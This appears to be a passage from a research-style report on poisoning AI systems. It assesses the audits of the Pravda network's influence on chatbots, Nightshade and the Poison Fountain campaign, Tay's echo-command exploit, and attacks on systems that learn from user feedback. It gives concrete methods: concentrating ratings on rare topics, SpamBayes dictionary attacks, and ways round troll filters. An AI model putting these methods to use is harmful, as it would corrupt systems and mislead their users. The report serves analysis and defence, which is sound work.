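| Linked to a Pravda site | 56 (12.4%) | 34 (8.2%) |

The last row isn't an exact comparison, because NewsGuard counted only links to stories that spread false claims. Still, the studies differ much less in how often chatbots found the network's pages than in how often they repeated its claims. The wording of the questions probably explains part of the difference in repeated claims. NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, while Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it. In NewsGuard's test, six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that he had.

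Some chatbots made the error even when the question was neutral. When NewsGuard asked whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of ten chatbots wrongly said they had. NewsGuard's 33.6% figure combines all three types of prompt, and two thirds of the prompts either assumed the falsehood or tried to get the chatbot to produce it, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often someone asking an ordinary question would see a false claim.

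Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of mixing up claims the chatbot repeated with claims it flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard's scoring rules only partly support this criticism. An answer that called the claim misinformation counted as a refutation, but one that repeated the claim and merely urged caution counted as misinformation.

NewsGuard's later numbers don't show whether the problem is growing. The Odessa Journal puts the share of false information in leading chatbots at 18% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, but another NewsGuard audit, in July 2024, had already found 32% for false stories created by Dougan. The two 2024 results differ so much that a change between audits may reflect the choice of claims. In an informal retest in November 2025, an author at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims NewsGuard had tested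 and linked to fact-checkers.

### The data-void explanation

A data void is a topic on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches the web for such a topic may find only unreliable pages and use them. Alyukov and colleagues think data voids explain their results better than deliberate manipulation does. None of the 96 answers about well-known claims linked to a Pravda site, compared with 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 of the 160 answers about obscure details. They argue that if grooming had worked, the links should have appeared across all kinds of questions.

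The pattern is weaker evidence than the totals suggest, because the 96 answers came from only three questions and Copilot produced 28 of the 34 links. Training on poisoned text would also tend to produce the same pattern. Poison has the most influence where clean text is scarce, so a groomed model should make most of its errors on obscure topics. Comparing well-known and obscure claims therefore can't distinguish a gap in search results from a gap in training data.

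The links are better evidence for retrieval, because a chatbot that lists a working address has probably just looked the page up. But only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so at least 17 of the 21 false answers had no such link. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never linked to a Pravda site. Its errors could have come from other websites, from training or from invention. Alyukov and colleagues say they can't rule out invention, but they think it unlikely because several chatbots made the same errors and none supplied fake addresses.

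Data voids and manipulation can also occur together. Lawfare, a publication on security and law, describes how propagandists can spread a story through fringe sites until search engines find it. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network deliberately fills data voids, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not other media have covered the subject. Someone trying to fill them would probably concentrate on neglected subjects.

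### How to tell training from retrieval

In one of NewsGuard's examples, a chatbot repeated the story about the burned effigy and cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its audit on 6 March. The chatbot almost certainly found the article through a search, because two weeks is far too short for a developer to collect an article, train a model on it and release the model. Auditors could use dates this way systematically by comparing a chatbot's responses to claims published before and after its model's training data ends.

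Auditors could also turn off web search. A model that still repeats a claim must be relying on its training or guessing. To estimate how much is guessing, auditors can mix in similar claims that they made up and never published. If a model without web access accepts 12% of the network's claims and 11% of the invented ones, training on the network's articles probably explains very little of the 12%. Each question needs a new conversation, because chatbots use what a person has already told them. This doesn't change the model's parameters, although Riddle Russia, a site about Russian politics, describes it as learning.

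Even a large difference wouldn't prove that the Pravda sites were responsible. The sites copy their stories, so the model may have learned a claim from Russian state media instead. Auditors would need to look for details that appear only in the Pravda versions, such as a particular translation error.

Finding out whether the articles entered a training set is easier, at least for public datasets, because anyone can search them for the network's web addresses. Only the developer can check a private dataset. Some of the articles probably got through. DCLM's filters kept only 0.2% of ordinary web pages, but if a crawler had saved all 3.7 million articles and filters kept them at that rate, about 7,400 would remain.

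The most direct way to test whether the articles changed a model is to train it twice, with and without them. This is too expensive for the largest models, but researchers could do it with small ones.

Neither audit made any of these comparisons. Sadeghi and Blachez describe the network as infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots. But the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* cites their audit and states that the articles enter the chatbots' training data. NewsGuard's report encourages this reading because it explains how a flood of articles could influence training, although the audit didn't test that. The report also exaggerates in describing 3.6 million articles as "now incorporated" in chatbots' outputs, since the answers cited only 92 different articles.

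The network published millions of articles, and chatbots sometimes found and repeated them in early 2025. Some articles have probably entered training sets, but neither audit shows that they changed a model.

### Pictures that mislead image generators

Some artists alter their own work because they object to companies training image generators on it without permission. Nightshade, a free program from researchers at the University of Chicago, makes barely visible changes to a picture so that a model trained on it learns the wrong association.

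Image generators don't learn directly from pixels in the way people look at pictures. Many first use a network, F, to turn each picture into a list of numbers that represents its content. Suppose an artist wants to protect a picture x, which shows a dog. Nightshade takes a picture of something else, a, such as a cat, and searches for a change δ that makes

‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖

as small as possible, while keeping δ too small to be conspicuous. The double bars measure the distance between the two lists of numbers. The altered picture still looks like a dog to a person, but the network represents it much as it represents the cat. If a developer trains on enough of these pictures with the caption "dog", the generator starts to draw cats when a user asks for dogs.

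Nightshade is a clean-label attack because the caption correctly describes what a person sees. As with rare phrases in text, uncommon subjects and styles should be easier to poison. The attack depends on the developer's network resembling the one the artist's copy of Nightshade used. Otherwise, the developer's network may still represent an altered picture of a dog as a dog.

Anyone can run the program, so a developer can use it to alter a large collection of pictures and train a detector on the originals and altered copies. The developer could then discard altered pictures or train another network to undo the changes. Discarding them would stop someone who wants to damage the generator, but it would suit an artist who only wants to keep their work out of training. Undoing the changes would defeat both, because the developer could then train on the pictures without the damage.

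Laboratory tests can show that altered pictures change a generator when researchers choose the training data, but not that a commercial generator has trained on enough of them to be affected. Artists usually can't inspect a company's dataset to check. Thomson, a lecturer in visual communication, defends poisoning as a response to a violation of artists' moral rights, an argument that doesn't depend on whether the generator gets worse. He compares poisoning to make-up patterns that artists designed to defeat facial recognition.

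### Corrupted text for crawlers

Poison Fountain, the service whose faulty text Zhang and colleagues ran through filters, became public in January 2026 and openly aims to damage language models. Its website, as quoted by Futurism, states that "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species" and attributes this view to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. An anonymous source told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major US AI companies. According to *'Otrovat ćemo vam modele'*, a Croatian news report from 24sata, the organisers consider regulation too slow and want to attack the data that AI depends on.

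Poison Fountain asks website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to its corrupted data, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. The data is meant to look normal, but code, for example, may contain a logical error that a model could learn to reproduce.

Research showing that small amounts of poison can work encouraged Poison Fountain's organisers. But the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments taught models to respond to a particular trigger, while the organisers want to make models less reliable in general. That usually takes far more poison, so a few hundred pages of assorted mistakes shouldn't have a comparable effect.

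People who discuss these tools online disagree about whether the text gets through developers' filters. Zhang and colleagues found 11 discussion threads in which people said it does and 16 in which people expected the filters to remove it. The researchers' own tests partly support both sides, because the result depended heavily on which dataset's filters they used.

They also studied Iocaine and Nepenthes, two programs that trap crawlers in endless pages of generated text. Nepenthes uses a Markov generator, which chooses each word based on the few words before it, so short phrases may sound natural even though the text as a whole makes no sense. Such programs can waste a crawler's time even if a developer later discards every page. They found one page of this kind in FineWeb, but its presence doesn't show that it affected a model.

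The most visible successes of 2026 probably involved retrieval, because they appeared in search summaries, which draw on current web pages. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit group about poisoning that gained 46,000 followers between January and August. Coordinated groups once got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. Wilkowski's *AI poisoning* (2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews in search results described an invented cat that wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese.

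### Harm to other people

Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026), an essay that first appeared in The Conversation, places data poisoning in a tradition of protest and sabotage. Its examples include Rosa Parks' refusal to give up her bus seat, farm workers who broke machinery and hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls. The main objection is that such tactics can harm bystanders, such as the hotel guests who got the salt. If Poison Fountain succeeded, the first people to suffer would be those who relied on a model's faulty code or false answers, many of whom would have had no say in how the developer collected its data.

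24sata's report raises this objection on behalf of everyone who depends on search, summaries and automation. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a "huge risk of collateral damage". The damage might also miss the companies the protesters are targeting. A large company can afford its own filters, while a university group that relies on a public dataset may have to accept whatever the dataset's publishers let through.

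Someone who shares Poison Fountain's view of machine intelligence could answer that slowing down a threat to humanity justifies making chatbots less reliable. This defence only works if the poison slows development, and developers might improve their filters instead. Wilkowski thinks it is often possible to manipulate AI systems, but he doubts that such methods count as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

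Altering one's own pictures is easier to defend. A picture altered with Nightshade enters a training set only if somebody collects it, and the artist hasn't published a false statement that people might believe. But users of an affected image generator would get worse pictures, even if they had never copied an artist's work.

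## The Tay chatbot

People who talk to a deployed chatbot may be able to influence it directly, whereas a protester who publishes corrupted text has to wait for a developer to collect it. The usual example is Tay, which Microsoft released in March 2016 and withdrew within a day because it was posting racist abuse on Twitter. Security references and textbooks cite Tay as a case of data poisoning. That is correct only if Tay learned from some users' messages and used what it learned in replies to others, which the public evidence doesn't establish.

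### From XiaoIce to Twitter

Tay followed XiaoIce, a chatbot Microsoft released in China in 2014, according to Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*. *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), a Microsoft blog post by head of research Peter Lee, reports that XiaoIce had 40 million users, while other figures from 2016 are 15 million and 20 million. Lee wrote that XiaoIce's success made Microsoft wonder whether a similar chatbot would appeal to people in a very different culture.

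Microsoft aimed Tay at Americans aged 18 to 24. On Tay's website, quoted in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016), Microsoft described the chatbot as research on "conversational understanding" and told users that chatting with Tay would make it smarter.

Neff and Nagy (2016) report in *Talking to Bots* that Tay used the same technology as XiaoIce. Both programs could store conversations, search them for situations like the current one and rank the possible answers. XiaoIce's developers claimed that its stored situations covered 51% of common human conversations. Microsoft trained Tay on public data from which it had removed personal details, as Fortune (2016) reported on launch day, and on material from improvisational comedians.

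Tay went online on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Within hours it was praising Hitler, denying the Holocaust and promoting conspiracy theories. It also insulted Zoe Quinn, a video game designer who had been a target of the Gamergate harassment campaign.

Microsoft deleted some of the posts and took Tay offline after about 16 hours. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, an average of 100 a minute. Neff and Nagy report about 93,000 tweets on the account at the end of April, and the deletions may explain the difference.

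Lee apologised on 25 March and wrote that Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident it could better anticipate malicious users. Five days later, Tay was back on Twitter. It posted about smoking cannabis, then got stuck in a loop, telling users several times a second that they were too fast and should rest. Microsoft took it down again and said it had put Tay online by accident during testing.

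In December 2016, Microsoft released a successor, Zo, at first only on Kik. Zo generally avoided politics, the Quran and the Torah, although it would talk about Christianity. It wouldn't discuss the Middle East even with a user who lived there, according to The Hustle's *Why, though?*. Yet in a 2017 conversation about healthcare, it told a reporter that the Quran was violent. Microsoft shut Zo down in stages during 2019. Blocking topics can reduce offensive replies whatever their cause, so Zo's design doesn't show what went wrong with Tay.

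### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft first blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay’s commenting skills", in a statement quoted in Popular Science's *Here’s How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot*. In his apology, Lee wrote that Microsoft had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay, but had made a "critical oversight" for one specific attack. He said that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay", and accepted full responsibility on Microsoft's behalf for not foreseeing it.

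Lee didn't identify the vulnerability, as BBC's *Tay* (2016) pointed out, and Microsoft never published how it worked. His wording fits more than one mechanism. A "specific vulnerability" that engineers were working to fix sounds like a single flaw, such as a command they should have disabled. But Lee also seemed to describe learning from users when he wrote that Microsoft had expected Tay to improve by talking to more people, and that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people".

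People who have tried to work out what happened have suggested three mechanisms, and more than one may have been at work.

| Mechanism | What a malicious user changes | Effect on replies to other users | Data poisoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo command | Tay's next post | None | No |
| Reply based on the current conversation | The input, and perhaps Tay's record of that user | None | No |
| Carry-over between users | The material behind Tay's replies to everyone | Abuse can appear in them | Yes, if Tay trained on the messages |

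Even if users' messages carried over into Tay's later conversations, this might not be data poisoning in the strict sense. If Tay searched a store of those messages without training on them, planting a message there would be closer to planting a page for a retrieval system to find.

### The echo command

The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the day from tweets and from posts on /pol/, a board on the website 4chan whose users enjoy provoking people. The board's first thread about Tay began at 11:00. For nearly six hours, its users tried to provoke Tay more or less at random, and the blog found no sign that they knew how Tay worked or had changed it. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would post any text that followed the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later instructions were on the board.

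This fits Microsoft's account well, since it includes both a specific flaw and people telling each other how to exploit it. The user writes the abuse and Tay only publishes it, so this isn't data poisoning. The blog's author originally believed that Tay also absorbed the echoed text and reused it later, but withdrew the claim after searching for examples and finding none.

A follow-up post, *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), tried to trace the command to ALICE, an older chatbot whose hand-written rules anyone can copy. ALICE's rules cover "repeat after me", but the version the author tried answered it with three dots and echoed text only after "repeat this". The comparison shows that chatbots commonly had echo rules, but it is weak evidence that Microsoft copied ALICE's. Tay had other fixed responses, including one about Gamergate, so a hand-written echo rule is plausible.

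It is unclear how many of the abusive posts were text that users had told Tay to repeat. Many of the images in news reports seem to have come from people who had provoked Tay, and a screenshot of a reply may leave out the message before it. Someone who wanted to show that Tay had become racist had a reason to crop out the command.

### Replies to the current conversation

The echo command can't explain all of Tay's offensive replies. The blog's author found a reply linking the comedian Ricky Gervais to Hitler and totalitarianism in a thread where nobody had used the command. When a reporter for MIT Technology Review tweeted doubts that Tay could summarise an encyclopedia entry, Tay replied with an obscene remark about the singer Taylor Swift, whom the reporter had mentioned to it earlier. Users also got offensive comments by sending Tay pictures, according to Neff and Nagy, and a command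 that repeats text wouldn't produce those.

A program that ranks stored answers could produce such replies without learning anything from Twitter. Suppose it stores a million exchanges from public websites, and a user asks about a politician. The program finds similar questions and picks from the answers people gave. If many of those answers were abusive, it may post an abusive one. A user can deliberately get offensive replies by choosing subjects that people often discuss offensively. The fault would lie in Microsoft's filtering of its original data, but this would be poisoning only if somebody had planted the abuse there.

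Tay's ordinary conversation was also erratic. On launch morning it asked a writer whether "Gluten Free" was a human religion (Public Radio Tulsa, 2016). A program that makes odd connections between subjects will sometimes make offensive ones, especially when thousands of people are steering the conversation towards Hitler.

Tay may also have remembered individual users. Fortune reported that it would record its conversations with people to tailor its speech to them. Someone who had spent an hour sending Tay abuse might therefore have received worse replies than a newcomer, and this change would have lasted, but only for that person. The reports show that Microsoft intended Tay to adapt in this way, but they do not show that the adaptation produced any particular post.

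### Carry-over from one user to others

The main evidence that users' messages affected Tay's replies to other people is Microsoft's description of its products. Microsoft promised that Tay would get smarter through conversation, and the head of XiaoIce's development team had written that XiaoIce was in a "self-learning and self-growing loop". If Tay worked in the same way, malicious users could have changed its replies to everyone. But those statements don't specify when the learning took place. Microsoft could have saved the conversations and trained a new version weeks later, in which case nothing users wrote on 23 March would have changed Tay that day.

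News reports often assumed that Tay learned immediately from what users told it. PCWorld was more cautious, writing that "many believe" Tay would learn a phrase after repeating it. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Trust Case Study 1* (2025) describes an exchange that looks like learning, in which a user suggested that Jews were probably behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Tay soon posted the accusation as a fact. But Tay might have been replying to the same user, or the accusation might have come from its original data, which could easily have included such a common online conspiracy theory.

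Tay's apparent decline over the day isn't good evidence that it learned from its users. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes it as repeating users at first and eventually generating its own abuse. Even if that was the order, a chatbot that learns nothing can appear to get worse when its users' messages do. Suppose it replies offensively to 30% of provocative messages and 0.1% of others. If 1% of messages are provocative, about 0.4% of its replies will be offensive. If news of the chatbot attracts more people who want to provoke it, and provocative messages rise to 40% of the total, about 12% of its replies will be offensive, a thirtyfold increase with no change to the program.

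Carry-over would be clear if a user gave Tay an unusual phrase that didn't exist online before, and Tay later used it with someone who had never mentioned it. The phrase would identify the source, just as a translation error would if it appeared only on the Pravda network's sites. Exploring Possibility Space's search for reused text came close to this test and found nothing, but one person searching a small part of 96,000 tweets could easily have missed an example.

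The blog quotes a forum post by another developer, whose chatbot began making racist remarks a day or two after going live. The developer traced the remarks through the logs to one hostile user, and they became less frequent over the following months as the chatbot learned from other people. If this account is accurate, carry-over was possible in chatbots of that period. Logs like these are better evidence, and Microsoft could have checked its own in the same way.

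An anonymous commenter on the blog claimed to have worked on Tay and called it a search engine, not AI. Nobody has verified the claim. If true, it would fit the explanation based on stored answers, but it wouldn't rule out carry-over, because a search engine can add new material to its index.

The echo command has the strongest evidence of the three. Tay must have produced at least the posts that weren't echoes by replying in some way to the current conversation. Carry-over is also possible, but none of the posts described here require it as an explanation.

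### Security catalogues

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the case as "Tay Poisoning". Its summary, which PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* reproduces, attributes the abuse to Tay's machine-learning capabilities, which let conversations influence it directly. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues also classifies the case as poisoning. eCampusOntario's *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?*, a textbook chapter, says malicious users manipulated Tay's learning process.

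MITRE's *Poison Training Data* defines poisoning as modifying a dataset or its labels to embed vulnerabilities in AI models trained on it. Tay's case meets this definition only if users' tweets entered a dataset from which Tay then learned. The ATLAS summary doesn't show that they did, because a conversation can influence a chatbot's replies without changing any training data.

ATLAS has a separate category, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, for manipulating what a system keeps from a conversation or in its memory. MITRE wrote it for agents built on large language models, which came much later than Tay, but it is a better fit than training-data poisoning for a chatbot that adapts to the current user.

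### Who was responsible

In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) hold Tay's developers responsible. They use the term "learning software" for any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. Developers can't be confident how such a program will behave once the public can reach it, so they should expect unwelcome behaviour and prepare for it. The paper argues that this uncertainty does not excuse them for releasing the program.

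Miller and colleagues want developers to control what software learns from at first, test it for longer and be open about what they don't understand. They also call for stronger regulation and for review boards like those that approve university experiments on people. They point to Candid, a social network whose software learned to classify users' posts but didn't write any, as a safer way to study conversation.

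Their claim that Microsoft should have foreseen misuse holds under all three explanations. Microsoft had built filters and run stress tests, so it evidently expected some abuse, and Twitter's harassment problem was well known. In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, Bryson (2016) agreed that Microsoft should have known better, but gave it credit for taking responsibility for the mistake.

The argument for special duties is harder to base on Tay because Miller and colleagues assume, but don't demonstrate, that the chatbot learned from its users. If most of the harm came from an echo command, ordinary software testing should have caught the problem. *Exploring Possibility Space* draws this conclusion and blames poor quality control. A forgotten command isn't a good reason to regulate learning software more strictly, though there may be other good reasons to do so.

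Miller and colleagues also claim that human monitoring would have kept all the offensive posts from the public. That would have required someone to approve each post before it appeared. At 100 posts a minute and ten seconds per post, Microsoft would have needed about 17 people checking without a break. A company of its size could have managed that for a day, or admitted fewer users at the start.

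Neff and Nagy instead treat Tay's behaviour as a joint product of its users and its design, which they call "symbiotic agency". They studied 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user. Some described Tay as the victim of human nastiness, while others saw it as a sign that technology was getting out of control. Neff and Nagy state that they don't try to explain how or why Tay became antisocial, so the tweets are evidence only of what people believed about Tay.

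To support their view, Neff and Nagy point out that similar code had worked well in China, in the chatbot XiaoIce, and failed on Twitter. The comparison suggests that the users mattered. But the two chatbots also differed in language, training data and how publicly people used them, and XiaoIce had been running for well over a year when Tay launched. If Tay had an echo command and XiaoIce didn't, their code also differed in the most important respect.

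Under any of the three explanations, users and Microsoft jointly produced Tay's output, since users wrote the messages and Microsoft decided what the program would do with them. Joint production therefore can't help us choose between the explanations, and it doesn't settle how to divide the blame. In *Tay is you*, Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019) argue that responsibility requires agency and rationality, so the chatbot can't be directly responsible.

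### Citing the case

Tay shows how quickly users can make a company's chatbot publish abuse, and how a developer can test extensively and still miss a simple exploit. It also shows how little outsiders can establish when the company doesn't publish a technical explanation.

Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether the messages users sent to Tay changed the model at all, so the case shouldn't serve as proof that users poisoned a model, or as a measure of how many messages or hours that takes. Later systems whose operators openly train on user feedback provide better evidence on those questions.

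## How users can steer a system that learns from them

Operators of spam filters and chatbots often train these systems on what users write or how users react, because users notice faults that the developers missed. This lets users change a system's behaviour for everyone, and an attacker needs only the ordinary interface to poison it.

### The feedback loop

Some of the people who see the system's answer react to it, perhaps by pressing a thumbs-up button or reporting an error. The operator decides which reactions to keep and how much weight to give each one, then updates the system. People react to the updated system's answers, and those reactions go into the next update.

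A coordinated group that rates every message can gain influence far out of proportion to its size, because most users rarely give feedback. Users of BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in August 2022, rated only about 4.5% of its messages, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023). The group's members also choose what to ask the chatbot, so they can direct their ratings to one subject. If the operator counts all ratings equally, members can gain more influence by opening extra accounts.

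Repeated updates can make an attack easier. Users can approve a false answer only when the system gives it. If a chatbot gives a certain false answer 1% of the time, a group that asks the question 5,000 times gets about 50 chances to approve it. If the next update raises the rate to 4%, the same number of questions gives them about 200. But other users will also see the false answer more often, and they can vote it down. The outcome depends on how many honest users ask that question and rate the reply. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) leave open whether errors would grow over repeated rounds of learning or correct themselves.

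### A third of the ratings from 0.02% of the users

Suppose a chatbot's million users leave 10,000 ratings between two updates. A group with 200 accounts adds 25 ratings from each, or 5,000 in total. The group controls 0.02% of the accounts but supplies a third of the 15,000 ratings.

The group can have much more influence on a rare topic. Suppose the 10,000 honest ratings cover 1,000 topics evenly, so each topic has ten. If the group spreads its 5,000 ratings the same way, it adds five to each topic and remains outnumbered on all of them. If it puts all 5,000 on one topic, it supplies 99.8% of the ratings there. It would need only 11 ratings for a majority on that topic, which a single account could supply.

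Rare kinds of feedback are just as exposed. In three and a half months, BlenderBot 3's users marked fewer than 3,000 of its 2.8 million messages as inappropriate. Five thousand false reports from one group would have outnumbered all the real ones.

The operator could limit how many ratings count from each account. A limit of two would cut the group's contribution from 5,000 ratings to 400, or 3.8% of the total if no honest user has left more than two. But those 400 ratings, all on one topic, would still far outnumber the ten honest ones. Even if each account could rate a topic only once, the group would supply 200 of the 210 ratings on that topic.

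Account limits therefore protect the system's general behaviour much better than its answers on rare topics. To protect those answers, the operator could ignore ratings until enough apparently independent people have left them, or cap the effect of feedback on any one topic. Either rule would also slow honest corrections on rare topics, where they may matter most.

### Poisoning a spam filter by sending it mail

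An attacker can poison a spam filter without giving any false feedback. In Nelson and colleagues' attack on SpamBayes, the attacker sends messages full of ordinary words to an organisation that regularly retrains its filter on the mail it receives, and the recipients correctly label those messages as spam.

SpamBayes gives each word w a score of

S(w) / (S(w) + H(w)),

where S(w) is the share of spam messages that contain the word and H(w) is the share of legitimate messages that do. It then adjusts the scores of words it has seldom seen, and combines the most telling scores in a message.

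Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and a common word appears in 50 of the spam messages and 450 of the legitimate ones. The word's score is 0.1, a strong sign of legitimate mail. Adding 101 spam messages that contain the word raises its score to only 0.25. A rarer word, which appears in 5 spam messages and 45 legitimate ones, also starts at 0.1, but the same attack raises its score to 0.70. Legitimate mail is full of rare words such as names and technical terms, so an attack that covers a large vocabulary can do a lot of damage.

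Nelson and colleagues built their attack emails from the 90,000 most common words on Usenet, a collection of online discussion groups. When 101 of these emails made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. But the emails were so long that, at 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as all the original mail, or about 86% of the total. A limit on message length would have stopped this version, though an attacker might spread the words over more messages.

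An earlier experiment found a smaller effect. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes how Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. The share of flagged messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

An attacker who wants to block one message needs fewer words but has to guess what the message will contain. A contractor, for example, might send spam with the names of a competitor's staff and products so that the filter blocks the competitor's bid. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 target messages, adding 300 attack emails to 5,000 ordinary ones. When they guessed 30% of the words in each target, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets.

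Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) is a defence against poisoned emails in a spam filter's training data. For each new email, it trains small filters with and without that email and compares how well they sort known mail. If the email makes the results much worse, the operator leaves it out of training. In a small experiment, RONI caught every email that contained a whole dictionary and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It couldn't identify emails aimed at a single future message, because the known mail contained nothing like that message. A chatbot operator who tests new feedback only on general questions could miss an attack on a rare topic in the same way.

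These attacks block legitimate mail. To get spam into inboxes, an attacker would want the filter to learn from spam labelled as legitimate. On a mail service that trains on its users' reports, spammers could try to do this by opening accounts, sending themselves spam and reporting it as "not spam". Nelson and colleagues didn't test false labels but expected them to allow stronger attacks.

### Helpers and trolls on BlenderBot 3

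Shuster, Xu and colleagues at Meta planned for malicious users from the start, and *BlenderBot 3* (2022) cites Tay as a warning. Their chatbot could search the web and remember earlier conversations. Each message had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users who pressed thumbs-down could choose a reason, such as "off topic" or "rude".

BlenderBot 3 didn't train on this feedback immediately. The researchers planned to collect it and update the model in large batches. A delay gives the operator time to look for suspicious accounts before their ratings have any effect, but bad ratings still get through if nobody finds them. The delay also makes it harder for attackers to learn which tactics work, because they have to wait for the next version to see a result.

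To find users who give wrong labels, Ju and colleagues compared filters that judge each example separately with filters that also consider the rest of a user's behaviour. Their benchmark simulated a chatbot that learns from its users' labels to recognise unsafe messages. "Helpers" always labelled messages correctly, while "trolls" gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The training set had 200 messages, about ten from each user.

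The filters work by cross-validation. The operator divides the data into parts, trains a model on all but one of them, and uses it to predict the labels in the remaining part. After doing this for every part, the operator can remove individual labels that differ from the predictions, or all the data from users whose labels differ too often.

Looking at each user's behavior across messages helps because trolls misbehave repeatedly. Suppose the model predicts the correct label 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent. A helper will disagree with it on 20% of messages, and a troll on 68%. One disagreement is weak evidence about a user, but ten messages provide much stronger evidence. Removing everyone with at least five disagreements in ten messages would remove about 94% of the trolls and 3% of the helpers.

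The table gives the error rates that Ju and colleagues measured on correctly labelled test messages. "Gaslight trolls" submit only subtle unsafe messages and always label them as safe. In the mixed groups, half the users are trolls.

| Training method | Helpers only | Helpers and trolls | Helpers and gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
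| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove suspicious users, then suspicious labels | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove all troll data, using the true identities | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Removing whole users did worse than removing individual labels because it also threw away the trolls' correct labels. Removing the worst users and then the suspicious labels from everyone else worked best against ordinary trolls, and lowered performance by only one percentage point when there were none.

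All of these filters made matters worse with gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because the training data contains no correctly labelled examples of such subtle messages, so the model that checks the labels has no good basis for rejecting the false ones. An operator is in the same position when a coordinated group supplies nearly all the ratings on a rare topic.

Ju and colleagues also tested a reputation score. It doesn't automatically remove everything from a suspicious user, but combines the trustworthiness of one example with the average for the user's other examples:

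score = α × (trust in this example) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's other examples).

With α = 0.5, an example with a trust of 0.6 scores 0.75 if the user's average is 0.9 and 0.4 if it is 0.2. An operator who keeps everything above 0.5 would accept the label from the first user and reject the same label from the second. This method reduced the error with ordinary trolls from 31% to 15%. Like the reliability estimates that developers use for paid annotators, it can miss attackers who rate honestly on most topics and lie about one.

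The simulated trolls neither cooperated nor tried to avoid detection, so the results are a poor guide to how the filters would perform against an organised group. Methods that assess each user as a whole also did better in a check on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3 users, but that check measured how well the methods detected bad messages rather than false ratings.

### What BlenderBot 3 learned from its users

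Xu and colleagues later trained an improved version, BlenderBot 3x, on the conversations and ratings Meta had collected. They classified about 30% of participants as adversarial because more than 5% of the messages in their conversations set off the safety filter.

Many of these people still seem to have rated the chatbot honestly. In adversarial conversations, paid reviewers approved of 80.9% of the messages that users had liked, compared with 76.6% of the messages without a rating. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 91.7% and 84.8%. Likes were therefore useful evidence in both groups, although slightly less so in adversarial conversations. An operator who discards all ratings from rude users will lose some good feedback.

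Disagreement with reviewers does not prove that someone is malicious. When users in ordinary conversations marked messages as inappropriate, reviewers considered 44% of those messages good. People disagree a lot about conversation, which makes a careful attacker somewhat harder to detect.

Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on 94,428 user ratings, and it predicted paid reviewers' judgements with 80.7% accuracy. Removing users who often disagreed with the model raised this to 82.0%. A reward model trained on 22,928 judgements from paid reviewers reached 88.8% with less than a quarter as much data, though the test favoured this model because reviewers also supplied the correct answers. Training on both sources gave 89.2%, so user ratings added little to the reviewers' judgements.

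Reviewers approved of 94.4% of the finished chatbot's responses, compared with 85.3% of its predecessor's. So an operator can learn from a public that includes many hostile people, at least when it filters their feedback and pays reviewers to judge some of the conversations. Xu and colleagues didn't test a coordinated attack.

Any filter that relies on a model's own judgement has another drawback, because user feedback is most useful where the model is wrong. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked language models to revise faulty answers from real conversations, with and without the user's comments. With the comments, a large model fixed 89% of the problems, up from 70%, and a small model fixed 53%, up from 26%.

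They then selected the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked another model which revision was better. It chose the corrected answer in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. These percentages are rough, because human annotators often disagreed with the automatic test of whether a real problem had been fixed. Still, a filter that removes whatever a model disagrees with may discard many of the corrections the operator wanted to collect, because it can't easily distinguish users who have information the model lacks from users who are lying.

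### Planting false claims with votes

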